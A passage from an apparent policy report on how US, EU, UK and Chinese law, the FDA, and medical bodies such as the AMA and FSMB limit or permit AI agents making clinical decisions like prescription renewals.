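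The right has also been hard to make effective. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* notes that no guidance exists for judging the quality of a human review under Article 22, so a careless click might satisfy the article. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) concludes that the right has neither ensured accurate decisions nor protected dignity, and that the law needs other ways to support human agency. In a clinic, these might include a patient's right to see the facts the agent used and to have a doctor reconsider a refusal.

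If the right belongs to the patient, she should generally be able to waive it. A patient who wants her tablets renewed at 11 p.m. and doesn't care who does it gains nothing from having to wait for a doctor. PHTI reports one participant's view that some patients will want to speak to their clinician before any change in medication, while others trust the traditional healthcare system less and may prefer an AI. Preferences may also shift. Ranisch and Salloch point out that mechanical ventilation helped change how people understood life and death, and agents may change what patients expect from doctors.

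A waiver means little if the patient has no real alternative. If the agent costs $5 and is available now, while the doctor costs $150 and has no appointments for six weeks, most people will choose the agent whatever they think of it. If nearly everyone waives the right, a clinic may employ fewer doctors, so patients who still want one will wait longer. The woman on the ventilator can't waive anything unless she left instructions beforehand. A reasonable rule would let patients waive human involvement in a routine renewal, require clinics to keep a doctor available for those who don't, and forbid relatives to waive it in decisions about life support.

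### When the alternative is no care

Everything so far assumes that a clinician is available. Many patients have no access to one, and if a clinician must decide, they go untreated. This is the most serious objection to human control in medicine, because a rule meant to protect patients can harm them. Answerability also becomes an argument against human control here. If an agent gives a man the wrong dose, his family can sue, but if he has a stroke while waiting for an appointment, they will usually have nobody to hold responsible.

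PHTI made the case for access in its February 2026 report on the workshop. Nearly half of US adults, about 120 million people, have high blood pressure. Effective drugs exist and are generally cheap, yet about three in four of these patients, roughly 90 million people, don't have the condition under control. Over a fifth of adults live with a mental illness, and many never get treatment because of cost or a shortage of clinicians. Workshop participants therefore wanted to compare autonomous AI with the care that patients in a given place actually get, which may be none.

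PHTI describes four levels of AI prescribing for high blood pressure. They differ from the five levels that Feng and colleagues use for agents in general, so the table gives the closest equivalent.

| PHTI level | What the AI does | What the clinician does | Closest role in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Displays blood-pressure trends | Reviews the data and decides on any change | Operator |
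| 2. Semi-autonomous | Recommends a change or flags readings that are out of range | Must approve | Approver of every change |
| 3. Supervised autonomy | Tells patients to change their dose, using an approved algorithm | Steps in only if a safety threshold is crossed | Approver of exceptions |
| 4. Full autonomy | Starts and adjusts prescriptions | Has no oversight role | Observer, at most |

Most products on the market are at level 1 or 2. They can save clinicians time, but they still need a clinician for every change, so they do little for patients without one. PHTI argues that getting the full value of AI requires progress towards levels 3 and 4.

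An invented example shows how strong the access argument can be. Suppose that treating 1,000 people for high blood pressure prevents 20 strokes over some years, and that errors seriously harm 2 of them if clinicians provide the treatment and 6 if an agent does. If the local clinicians have time for only 300 of the 1,000, they prevent 6 strokes and harm 0.6 people, for a net benefit of 5.4. The agent could treat all 1,000 for a net benefit of 14, even though it would harm patients three times as often. If clinicians kept their 300 and the agent took the other 700, the net benefit would rise to 15.2.

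The example assumes that the agent's treatment works as well as a clinician's, but PHTI has little evidence for this. The randomised trials it cites, one of them from 2008, tested levels 1 and 2, and the reductions in blood pressure it reports from them were modest. For level 3, PHTI relies on an uncontrolled trial of automated lifestyle coaching, which did not test an AI that changes drug doses. It cites no trial of level 4. Prescribing is also only part of the problem. PHTI lists screening, side effects and keeping patients engaged among the tasks that current care handles badly, and a renewed prescription helps only if the patient takes the drug.

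The report's recommendations come from a single workshop, where PHTI invited leaders from health systems, insurers, technology companies, investment firms, universities and federal agencies to discuss what it would take to scale up autonomous care. PHTI's list of invited groups doesn't include patient groups. Some participants had money at stake, and the meeting's rules kept speakers anonymous, so readers can't tell whether a remark came from a cardiologist or an investor. The workshop is the basis for the report's claim that autonomous AI is the way to reduce untreated high blood pressure, but not for its figures on the problem.

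Participants also disagreed about which patients should get autonomous AI first. Healthier patients are safer to start with, but those with serious illness or no doctor have the most to gain. PHTI mentions the idea of training an AI like a junior doctor, who earns more independence by showing competence. But starting with healthy patients who already get good care means testing the agent on the people who least need better access to it.

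Some people will object that poor patients would get software while rich ones kept their doctors. A government could instead train more clinicians or let pharmacists adjust blood-pressure drugs, which would improve access and keep a human in charge. This may well be the better choice if it can be done quickly, but a change that takes ten years would not help a man who is likely to have a stroke within five. He would still have no doctor if he were refused the agent.

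The access argument therefore justifies an exception for patients who would otherwise go without care, but it doesn't justify replacing a doctor the patient already has. Where the wait for a clinician exceeds a month, a regulator could let an agent adjust blood-pressure drugs on its own if the developer accepts liability and passes complicated cases to a doctor by video. The regulator would also have to check that clinics weren't cutting doctors' hours to create the waits.

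## What the law reserves to clinicians

A state that wanted to let an agent adjust blood-pressure drugs by itself would have to deal with several laws, because no single law requires a human in medicine. Software can comply with one of these laws and break another, since each binds a different party: device law binds the company that makes the software, licensing law whoever practises medicine, insurance law the insurer, and data protection law whoever uses a patient's records to make a decision about her.

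### When advice escapes device regulation

In the US, software intended to diagnose or treat disease is generally a medical device, and its maker usually needs the FDA's permission to sell it. In December 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software has to meet all four of these criteria:

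1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as lab results or practice guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables her to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

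The first criterion concerns the kind of data the software analyses and has little to do with autonomy. A single glucose result from a lab is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern. Software that analyses the stream is a device even if a doctor makes every decision.

The fourth criterion puts a human in charge. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what data and methods they used and how well the software did in testing. The software should also show the doctor what patient information is missing, such as a lab result. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the doctor is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. The guidance also cites automation bias as a concern in urgent decisions.

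But the criterion only requires the software to make independent review possible, so the software stays exempt even if a doctor accepts every recommendation in two seconds. In the experiments on automation bias, doctors could reject the AI's advice but often followed it when it was wrong. The FDA suggests that some developers may need to test whether doctors can use the information, but a developer can decide for itself that its product is exempt and start selling it.

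### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued the guidance on January 6, 2026, to replace the 2022 version, and made a minor correction on January 29. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes this substantial.

The biggest change is that the FDA now intends not to enforce its requirements for software that gives a single answer, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program can recommend a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a single answer was a device, so a developer who wanted the exemption had to offer a list of options even if only one made sense. The law firm Covington notes that the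 new guidance doesn't explain how developers should judge when only one option is appropriate.

The FDA made a similar concession for risk scores. Software may predict a patient's future risk of heart trouble from her weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test without FDA review, but a prediction for the next 24 hours still needs it. Gonzalez and Newberger observe that nobody can tell where the line falls between the two. They add that the agency has only promised not to enforce the rules, so it can change its policy without reinterpreting the statute.

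The new guidance calls for less detail about how the software works and more emphasis on showing doctors what matters most. This could improve review, since a busy doctor is more likely to read a short explanation than a long one. But the guidance's leniency towards single answers could make review worse, because doctors given a list at least have to choose.

Covington does not consider the revision a fundamental change. Software for urgent decisions is still a device, and so is software that gives recommendations to patients, although under other policies the FDA does not regulate some of it. The guidance doesn't directly address how the agency will treat newer products such as medical chatbots for clinicians or AI-generated prescription renewals.

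### One product, advising and acting

Suppose a company sells software for patients like the man whose blood-pressure prescription is about to run out. In the advising version, the software shows his doctor his last three clinic readings and his potassium result, and recommends renewing the tablets at the same dose. It links to the guideline it used and warns that his last kidney test was 14 months ago.

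This version meets the first criterion because a few readings from separate clinic visits don't count as a pattern, though hourly readings would. It meets the second because it analyses ordinary medical information. It meets the third if it gives the doctor several options, such as renewing the tablets, changing the dose or seeing the patient. If it only recommends renewal, the company has to rely on the FDA's leniency and be confident that renewal is the only appropriate option. It meets the fourth because the doctor can see the facts and the guideline, and has days to decide. The company can therefore sell it without going to the FDA.

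The acting version uses the same model and facts but sends the order to the pharmacy. It still meets the first two criteria. It fails the third because it replaces the doctor's judgement instead of giving her a recommendation, and the fourth because nobody reviews the basis for the order before it takes effect. Giving the doctor a log to read the next morning would not help, since the decision would no longer be hers.

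As a compromise, a company might let the order go out unless the doctor objects within an hour. The guidance has no example of this arrangement, but the arrangement would probably fail as well, because the software would work as designed even if the doctor never looked at the order.

The acting version fails the test, but device law still allows it if the company satisfies the FDA that the software is safe and effective, as the makers of autonomous eye screening did. UpDoc, a company based at Stanford Medicine, has obtained clearance for something close to the acting version. According to Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026), UpDoc's software manages insulin for patients with type 2 diabetes by talking to them between appointments and adjusting their doses within limits a clinician has set.

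The FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025, and the company announced it the following June as the first clearance for a product in which a large language model talks to patients. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get FDA clearance, describes the product as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. The clearance is therefore weak evidence that the FDA would let a language model choose doses without a fixed protocol.

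In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a different way to rate software that uses generative AI. It would rate each function by both how independently the software acts and how bad a wrong output would be. Innolitics gives some of the agency's examples. Software that independently prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank below software that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain would rank high even though it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating.

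This grid fits the reasons for human control better than the four criteria do, because it rates the action and the possible harm together. But it is far from being a rule. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper is neither policy nor draft guidance and doesn't indicate how much evidence each part of the grid would require. The FDA only asked questions about agents. One was whether fewer opportunities for human review call for extra oversight (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reported in October that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

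### Why an AI cannot prescribe

Even if the FDA cleared the acting version, the software could not lawfully renew the man's prescription in most of the country. Every US state bans practising medicine without a licence, and the ban generally covers diagnosing, treating and prescribing. States license people who have completed medical training and passed examinations, so software can't qualify. Federal law also bars pharmacists from dispensing a prescription medicine without a prescription from "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". According to the Associated Press (2026), these laws have underpinned American medicine for more than a century.

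The version that only advises raises no legal problem here, because the doctor prescribes. Products like UpDoc's fall in between. If the clinician's limits leave the software little to decide, it is arguably carrying out her order, but if they are wide, a state board might conclude that it is practising medicine. The law firm McGuireWoods warns that state rules on the practice of medicine still apply to such products after FDA clearance.

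The division between federal and state law is in dispute. Utah has suspended some of its own rules so that the company Doctronic can test prescription renewals by AI, and both the state and the company maintain that prescribing falls under state law on medical practice. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, counters that this use of AI is a device under the FDA's own guidance. Both positions could be right, since state law governs who may prescribe, while federal law governs what a company may sell and a state cannot waive the FDA's requirements.

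Representative David Schweikert introduced H.R. 238 in January 2025. The bill would change federal law to count an AI as a licensed practitioner if a state statute authorised it "to prescribe the drug involved" and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. The text appears in *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

The bill would not allow any AI to prescribe until a state passed a statute authorising it, and a waiver from a state agency might not be enough. According to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025), critics noted that the bill doesn't specify which drugs or settings it covers or whether a physician must review the prescriptions. Each state would have to settle those questions. A state could, for example, authorise renewals of blood-pressure tablets but exclude opioids.

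The bill's stated purpose is to "clarify" that an AI can qualify, which suggests that its supporters consider current law open to that reading. Penn LDI, however, concludes that the law is at best unsettled until such a bill passes. The bill has not left committee, and neither did Schweikert's 2023 version. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

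Another proposal would license the AI itself. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would give companies a two-year provisional licence to operate under state supervision. The AI would have to match or exceed human safety benchmarks, and regulators would have 90 days to decide on an application. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced bills based on the institute's model, with a "Board of Autonomous Medical Practice" to run the system, but both legislatures ended their sessions without passing them. Manatt Health, in its *Health AI Policy Tracker*, does not expect either bill to advance this year.

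### State limits on AI therapy

The strictest new laws in the US concern mental health. In Illinois, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act took effect in August 2025. Only a licensed professional may provide therapy to the public, including therapy through AI. The professional may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling, and for supporting tasks, such as keeping notes, but may not let it:

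- "make independent therapeutic decisions"
- "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication"
- generate treatment plans that the professional hasn't reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states

These bans differ in that they restrict AI's contact with clients as well as its decisions. AI may write a treatment plan if the therapist approves it, but it may not hold a therapeutic conversation with the client, even if the therapist reads every word. A study showing that an AI helped patients as much as a therapist would not change what the law allows.

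*Governing AI for Mental Health* points out that the act leaves physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional. If a psychologist and a psychiatrist treated the same patient with the same AI tool, the restrictions on professionals would apply only to the psychologist. Many people could break the law without realising it, since 56 percent of 1,742 psychologists in a national survey had used AI in their practice at least once in the previous year.

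Nevada's AB 406, in force since July 2025, is aimed more at developers. They may not offer an AI system "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental health care if a person provided it, or suggest that their system can provide such care. A general-purpose chatbot may therefore fall outside the ban, even though people also talk to these chatbots about their depression. The wording gives developers a reason not to design their products for therapy, and those who avoid doing so might also not test how their products respond to suicidal users.

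In 2026 Colorado and Maine adopted most of the Illinois approach. Vermont's law, in force since June 17, lets mental health professionals use AI if they review and approve the services, and exempts supervised research. Manatt Health reports that Colorado also barred insurers from paying for psychotherapy that an AI performs.

### Clinicians and insurers' denials

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, SB 1120, has applied to health insurers since January 1, 2025. Under the act, AI and other software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, and the reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history.

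Texas's SB 815, which took effect in September 2025, bars an insurer's reviewers from using an automated system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". Pierce writes in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that the law also lets the state's insurance department audit how insurers use AI.

Four more states restricted AI denials in 2026, but less strictly. According to Manatt Health's summary, Alabama, Colorado, Georgia and Minnesota prohibit insurers from relying solely on AI to deny coverage without human review. Minnesota's law took effect in August and Alabama's in October. Colorado's and Georgia's take effect on January 1, 2027.

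The difference in wording matters in a case like Cigna's, where doctors signed denials without opening the patients' files. Under a ban on denials made "solely" by AI, an insurer could argue that each signature was a human review. That argument would be much harder to make in California, because a doctor who hasn't opened the file can't have considered the patient's history. California's law also covers algorithms and other software, so it wouldn't matter that Cigna says its program doesn't use AI. Texas's law appears strict too, but if software recommends a denial and a doctor agrees after reading the file, it isn't clear whether the software "partly" made the determination.

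All six laws restrict denials and leave insurers free to automate approvals. But most Americans with insurance through work belong to plans in which the employer pays the claims itself, and federal law largely shields those plans from state regulation. State laws also don't control Medicare, the federal programme for older people. Since January 2026 Medicare has used companies with AI tools to review requests for certain treatments in six states, under a pilot called WISeR. The agency that runs Medicare says licensed clinicians make the final decision to refuse payment, but this is a condition of the pilot, which the agency could change more easily than a state could repeal a law.

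### Chatbots that claim a licence

California's AB 489, in force since January 1, 2026, bans AI products from using terms or design features that falsely imply that a licensed person is providing the care. A chatbot that calls itself "Dr. Lee" could violate the law even if its advice is sound. In 2026, six other states (Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) barred chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health providers. According to Manatt Health, several states also considered bans covering all licensed health professions, but none had passed by the time of its review.

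Older laws may already apply to AI chatbots. On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot platform Character.AI, under its decades-old Medical Practice Act. A character named Emilie had allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist and supplied a fake licence number. The company told Law360 that its characters are fictional and created by users, and that every chat carries a disclaimer. No court has yet ruled on the claims, according to Mondaq's *No AI Law, No Problem*.

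If Pennsylvania wins, states could act against a developer without passing a new law or waiting for a patient to be harmed. But the case is a limited guide to medical agents because the complaint relies heavily on the false licence. If a chatbot recommended the same drug but made clear that it was software, the state would have a harder case, because it would have to show that giving the advice was itself the practice of medicine.

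These laws prevent deception but do not require a clinician. A company can comply with AB 489 by renaming its chatbot and adding a notice, without changing the advice the chatbot gives.

### How much the states have done

State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026. By the end of July, 33 had become law in 22 states (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, Newsweek). Many of these laws require only disclosure, such as telling patients that software is recording their visit, so the number that reserve a decision to a clinician is much smaller.

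Some states have also loosened their rules. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a narrower one that exempts FDA-regulated devices and most activities of hospitals and clinics. Congress could override some state laws, but Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2026) calls this unlikely in the near term. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that companies facing 50 sets of rules might decide that smaller states are "not worth it". Patients in rural states with few doctors could then be the last to get the technology, although they arguably need it most.

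### Europe's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes a different approach. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the person who oversees the system must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot malfunctions
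- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular case
- stop the system safely

Article 26 puts a matching duty on the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that appointed a junior nurse to oversee an AI but didn't allow her to overrule it would breach this duty.

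None of this requires a person to approve each decision. A hospital could let software sign normal X-ray reports as long as a trained radiologist monitored it, could reverse a report and could shut the system down. When an AI identifies someone remotely, using biometric data such as their face, the same article generally forbids anyone to act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The EU's lawmakers therefore knew how to require a human decision in every case, but they did not require one in medicine.

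Article 14 also relies too much on awareness. A developer could meet the duty on automation bias with a warning and some training, but neither reliably prevents that bias. Planted errors misled doctors even after a 20-hour course on AI.

Medical software usually becomes high-risk under the EU's AI Act through the medical device rules. AI is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that an outside body must certify. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs such certification, so both versions of the blood-pressure product would probably be high-risk in the EU. The EU has no close equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a doctor can check. The act also lists some uses as high-risk regardless of the device rules, including sorting emergency patients by urgency.

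The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products such as medical devices. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 as part of the Digital Omnibus package moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early.

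In December 2025 the European Commission proposed further relief for medical devices, which would move them to a part of the act where the high-risk duties do not apply directly. If that became law, Article 14 would affect devices only to the extent that the EU wrote similar requirements into its device rules. Certification under those rules already requires evidence of safety and performance, but it does not reserve decisions to doctors, as ChestLink's certification shows.

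The EU mostly leaves rules on prescribing to its member states. But its law on cross-border care defines a prescription as one issued by a member of a regulated health profession, so an AI's prescription would not meet the definition.

### Decisions made solely by software

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, already limits medical AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

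Health data gets extra protection. An automated decision may use it only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and only with suitable safeguards for the patient's rights. A clinic therefore couldn't rely on its contract with the man who needs tablets. It could ask for his explicit consent to let an agent decide, but it would then have to let him contest the result and have a person review it.

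Whether a decision is "solely" automated depends on what the humans do. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, which concerned a German company that calculated credit scores for banks, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score could itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital whose doctors nearly always follow an AI's recommendation. The advising version of the blood-pressure product might then count as an automated decision in Europe, even though a doctor signs every order. In America, the product stays exempt as long as the doctor is able to review the advice. However, the SCHUFA case was about credit, and a hospital could reply that its doctors also examine the patient.

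Britain kept this law after leaving the EU but rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so a careless click of approval should not count as involvement. The act relaxed the rules for most automated decisions but kept tight limits on those that use health data.

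### Britain and China

British law reserves prescribing to people. A pharmacist may supply a prescription-only medicine only if it was prescribed by an authorised practitioner, such as a doctor, dentist, or nurse or pharmacist with a prescribing qualification. The law does not reserve diagnosis in the same way, so the NHS can let the AI system DERM discharge patients from the urgent skin cancer pathway without a dermatologist. The MHRA, which regulates medicines and devices, is still developing its approach to generative AI. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that British and American officials discussed their efforts to regulate it at a conference in October 2026.

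China has one of the most explicit bans. Its February 2022 national rules for online medical care require the doctor who sees the patient to write the prescription personally, and they forbid anyone to use AI to generate prescriptions automatically. The rules also forbid AI software to impersonate a doctor or take a doctor's place in providing care.

Read literally, China's ban goes further than American law. An American doctor may let software fill in the drug and dose and then sign the order, but in China an automatically generated draft might itself be illegal. The ban might be sensible if doctors tend to sign whatever the software drafts, but it gives up the benefits of a draft that a doctor checks properly, such as catching a drug interaction she had forgotten. The rules cover online care, so they don't settle what software may do in an ordinary hospital visit.

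### A human decision or only the possibility of one

Some of these laws prohibit an AI from handling a case without human review, even if it handles the case correctly. Others allow it as long as a person could have stepped in, or as long as a regulator has approved the software.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires | Is a human decision compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US prescribing law | Prescribers and pharmacists | A licensed practitioner issues the prescription | Yes, unless a state changes who may prescribe |
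| Illinois therapy act | Therapists and anyone who offers therapy | A licensed professional conducts the therapy | Yes |
| California and Texas insurance laws | Insurers | A qualified person decides on denials | Yes for denials, no for approvals |
| Chinese rules on online care | Online providers and their doctors | The doctor writes the prescription personally | Yes |
| FDA exemption for decision support | Software makers | A clinician can review the basis of the advice | No, but software that acts alone needs the FDA's permission |
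| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk AI | A person can understand, override and stop the system | No |
| EU and UK data protection law | Whoever decides using a patient's data | Meaningful human involvement, or an exception with safeguards | Yes by default, but explicit consent can replace it with review on request |

Laws that require a human decision do not necessarily ensure careful review. A licensed doctor who signs 40 prescription renewals in 20 minutes complies with US prescribing law. California's insurance law is unusual in specifying what the reviewer must consider.

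Better AI also affects the two groups of laws differently. A developer with good enough evidence can get its agent through FDA review, and it can meet Article 14 with training, an override and a stop button. But evidence can't make software a licensed practitioner, so even if the acting version of the blood-pressure product proved safer than any doctor, the company would still need a state to change its law or suspend it, as Utah has.

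## What medical bodies and hospitals require

A doctor who signs prescription renewals without reading them could lose her licence or be held liable in a lawsuit, even if she broke no statute. Statutes mostly determine who may make a clinical decision. Her profession and her employer largely determine how carefully she has to make it and how much of the work she may leave to software.

State medical boards license doctors and can suspend those who fall below the standard of care, meaning the conduct expected of a reasonably competent clinician. Courts use the same standard to judge negligence, and usually rely on testimony from other doctors to establish it. A professional body's guidelines can influence that testimony, though they aren't law. If most doctors come to check AI drafts line by line because their association recommends it, a doctor who doesn't will be easier to sue. The standard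 can also shift towards using AI. Once AI support is routine in breast screening, a radiologist who works without it may have to explain why she missed a cancer that the software would have marked.

Medicare pays only hospitals that meet its safety conditions, and a private accrediting body, the Joint Commission, checks most hospitals for compliance. In guidance published in September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI asked hospitals to set up governance for AI, monitor each tool after installing it and report safety problems. The guidance is voluntary, so for now a hospital's own policy matters more.

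These controls all apply to clinicians and hospitals, so they do much less to constrain a company that offers an agent directly to patients.

### The American Medical Association's position in 2026

The AMA lobbies legislators and influences what boards and courts regard as normal practice, though it can't discipline doctors. Between June and November 2026 it took four positions on how much AI may decide, and they are not entirely consistent.

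In June its policy-making body, the House of Delegates, adopted the principle that AI should be "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker", as the AMA announced. Yet the detailed policy doesn't ban autonomous tools. Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, reports that the AMA will seek laws under which autonomous or semi-autonomous tools for diagnosis, prescribing and other care must:

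- work within a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician
- respect continuity of care
- have transparent, auditable data showing that they are safe and effective
- comply with the relevant regulations, including those on liability and documentation
- follow the AMA's own policy on AI

How much autonomy the June policy allows depends on how broadly "at the direction of" is interpreted. The doctor of the man with the blood-pressure tablets could tell an agent to renew them for a year as long as his readings stay within limits. Under a broad interpretation, the agent would be acting at her direction even if she never saw the individual orders. A patient without a doctor couldn't use the agent, because nobody could direct it. The policy may therefore allow some autonomy within a medical practice while denying it to the patients who have the strongest case for it.

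Some delegates wanted to go further. AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026) lists a resolution titled "Prohibiting the Independent Practice of Medicine by Artificial Intelligence", which the committee recommended replacing, along with two others, with substitute text. An AMA (2026) resolution from physicians in private practice proposed model laws against using AI as a "prescriptive or care management substitute for a physician". It also called for stopping the federation of medical boards from enabling AI "providers" to get licences. But the delegates ordered a study of licensing, so the question was not fully settled in June.

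The AMA's June policies on insurers call for audits of the AI that insurers use to review care. Auditors would examine it at least once a year, and again after any material change to the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines. A hospital could apply the same rule to clinical agents, such as a renewal agent.

The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (August 2026) lists five responsibilities that doctors would keep once AI had taken over some of their work: human connection, clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing technology, and advancing the profession, which includes training new doctors. The AMA concedes that the aim is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today". Doctors can hand work to other professionals, patients or technology, provided this doesn't compromise accountability or trust.

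An agent could handle a routine renewal on those terms. But the framework has no test for deciding which tasks agents can take over, and it gives physicians a central role in choosing them. It also says medical education should preserve the independent expertise that doctors need to oversee AI, which would be harder if doctors handed most of the practice over to AI.

The framework came out in the same week as an opinion piece in *JAMA*, the AMA's own journal, that took nearly the opposite view. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel and his co-authors think AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work by 2030 and argue that keeping humans in the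 loop may make outcomes worse.

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, responded by asking whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Most people probably wouldn't, but that is an easy case for his side and doesn't help much with renewals. Whyte also told Axios that "simply performing a diagnostic test" isn't the practice of medicine, which he called an art. This may concede more than he intended, because if a test that produces a diagnosis isn't medicine, the AMA has less reason to insist that a physician be involved in it.

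The October framework dealt specifically with agents. Its principle is that they must earn clinical authority through evidence, and it poses four questions to guide liability and licensure (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). The principle is hard to reconcile with the June position, because a tool that may never make decisions cannot earn authority. How much the principle lets agents decide depends on whether agreement with doctors counts as evidence or only patients' outcomes do.

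In November the AMA adopted a policy that AI can't be licensed as a physician. In its press release, headlined "Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor", the AMA distinguishes between AI as a tool and the practice of medicine.

The October and November positions are compatible if "authority" means permission to do one task. A medical licence covers nearly all of medicine because it assumes that someone who has completed the training will recognise the limits of their competence. That assumption is a bad one for software that has done well on one task. An agent could still earn permission to renew blood-pressure tablets, as IDx-DR earned permission to screen for eye disease, without being called a physician.

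### The boards that license doctors

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the 70 boards that license and discipline US doctors. It can recommend policies but can't force a board to adopt them. In May 2024 the boards' delegates adopted a report on AI in clinical practice, which the FSMB announced as a set of best practices (FSMB, 2024). The report emphasised FSMB principles such as human accountability, informed consent and privacy. Under its recommendations, doctors who use AI remain responsible for the result and should be able to justify following a recommendation as well as rejecting one.

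That works for AI that advises a doctor. The report also recommended, according to JD Supra, that boards review their definitions of practising medicine so that they could oversee "those who provide healthcare, human or otherwise". Covering non-human providers matters much more now that companies are trying to sell care without a doctor.

In 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) set up a workgroup on AI in medicine. FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* particularly emphasizes AI that performs clinical functions "with limited or no direct physician supervision". The group will examine AI sold directly to patients, AI inside hospitals, and state sandboxes, in which a government suspends certain rules for a supervised trial. It will also consider patients' consent, documentation, and the standard of care for the AI tools themselves, then write recommendations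 or model guidelines for the boards.

It is unclear what software should be compared with when setting its standard of care. If an agent normally makes far fewer errors than a family doctor, holding it to the family doctor's standard would excuse mistakes that a well-made agent would have avoided. Holding it to the standard of the best agent available would be stricter, but could also drive out of use a cheap agent that was still better than nothing.

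Outside groups wanted the boards to act sooner. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (July 2026) asked the federation to get boards to oppose AI prescription renewals until their legality, safety and accountability had been reviewed further. Utah's licensing board had already called for suspending the trial in that state.

The FSMB's recommendations, which became news on December 8, call for tighter oversight and accountability for AI that delivers medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription (Landi, 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*). The article's web title describes this as a push for "doctor-level standards". Landi writes that the recommendations, if state boards adopt them, could have major implications for companies building such tools. A board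 might need new powers from its legislature before it could enforce them against a company, because its strongest penalties apply to people with licences.

Doctor-level standards could also be too low. After doctors pass their examinations, boards mostly wait for complaints, which would be a weak check on a language model. But boards could ask for things from software that no doctor could provide, such as a complete log of its decisions. They would also need reports of failures. Slides from the State of Utah on its AI work group list the lack of any standard reporting for near misses, bias or adverse events as a regulatory gap.

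### Medical bodies outside the US

The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, revised its statement on AI in October 2025. The statement adopts a principle called "physician in the loop", under which a licensed physician keeps the final authority over what AI recommends. This is stricter than the AMA's August framework, at least as written, because it leaves less room to hand whole tasks to AI. The statement isn't binding on doctors, but national associations can write it into their own codes.

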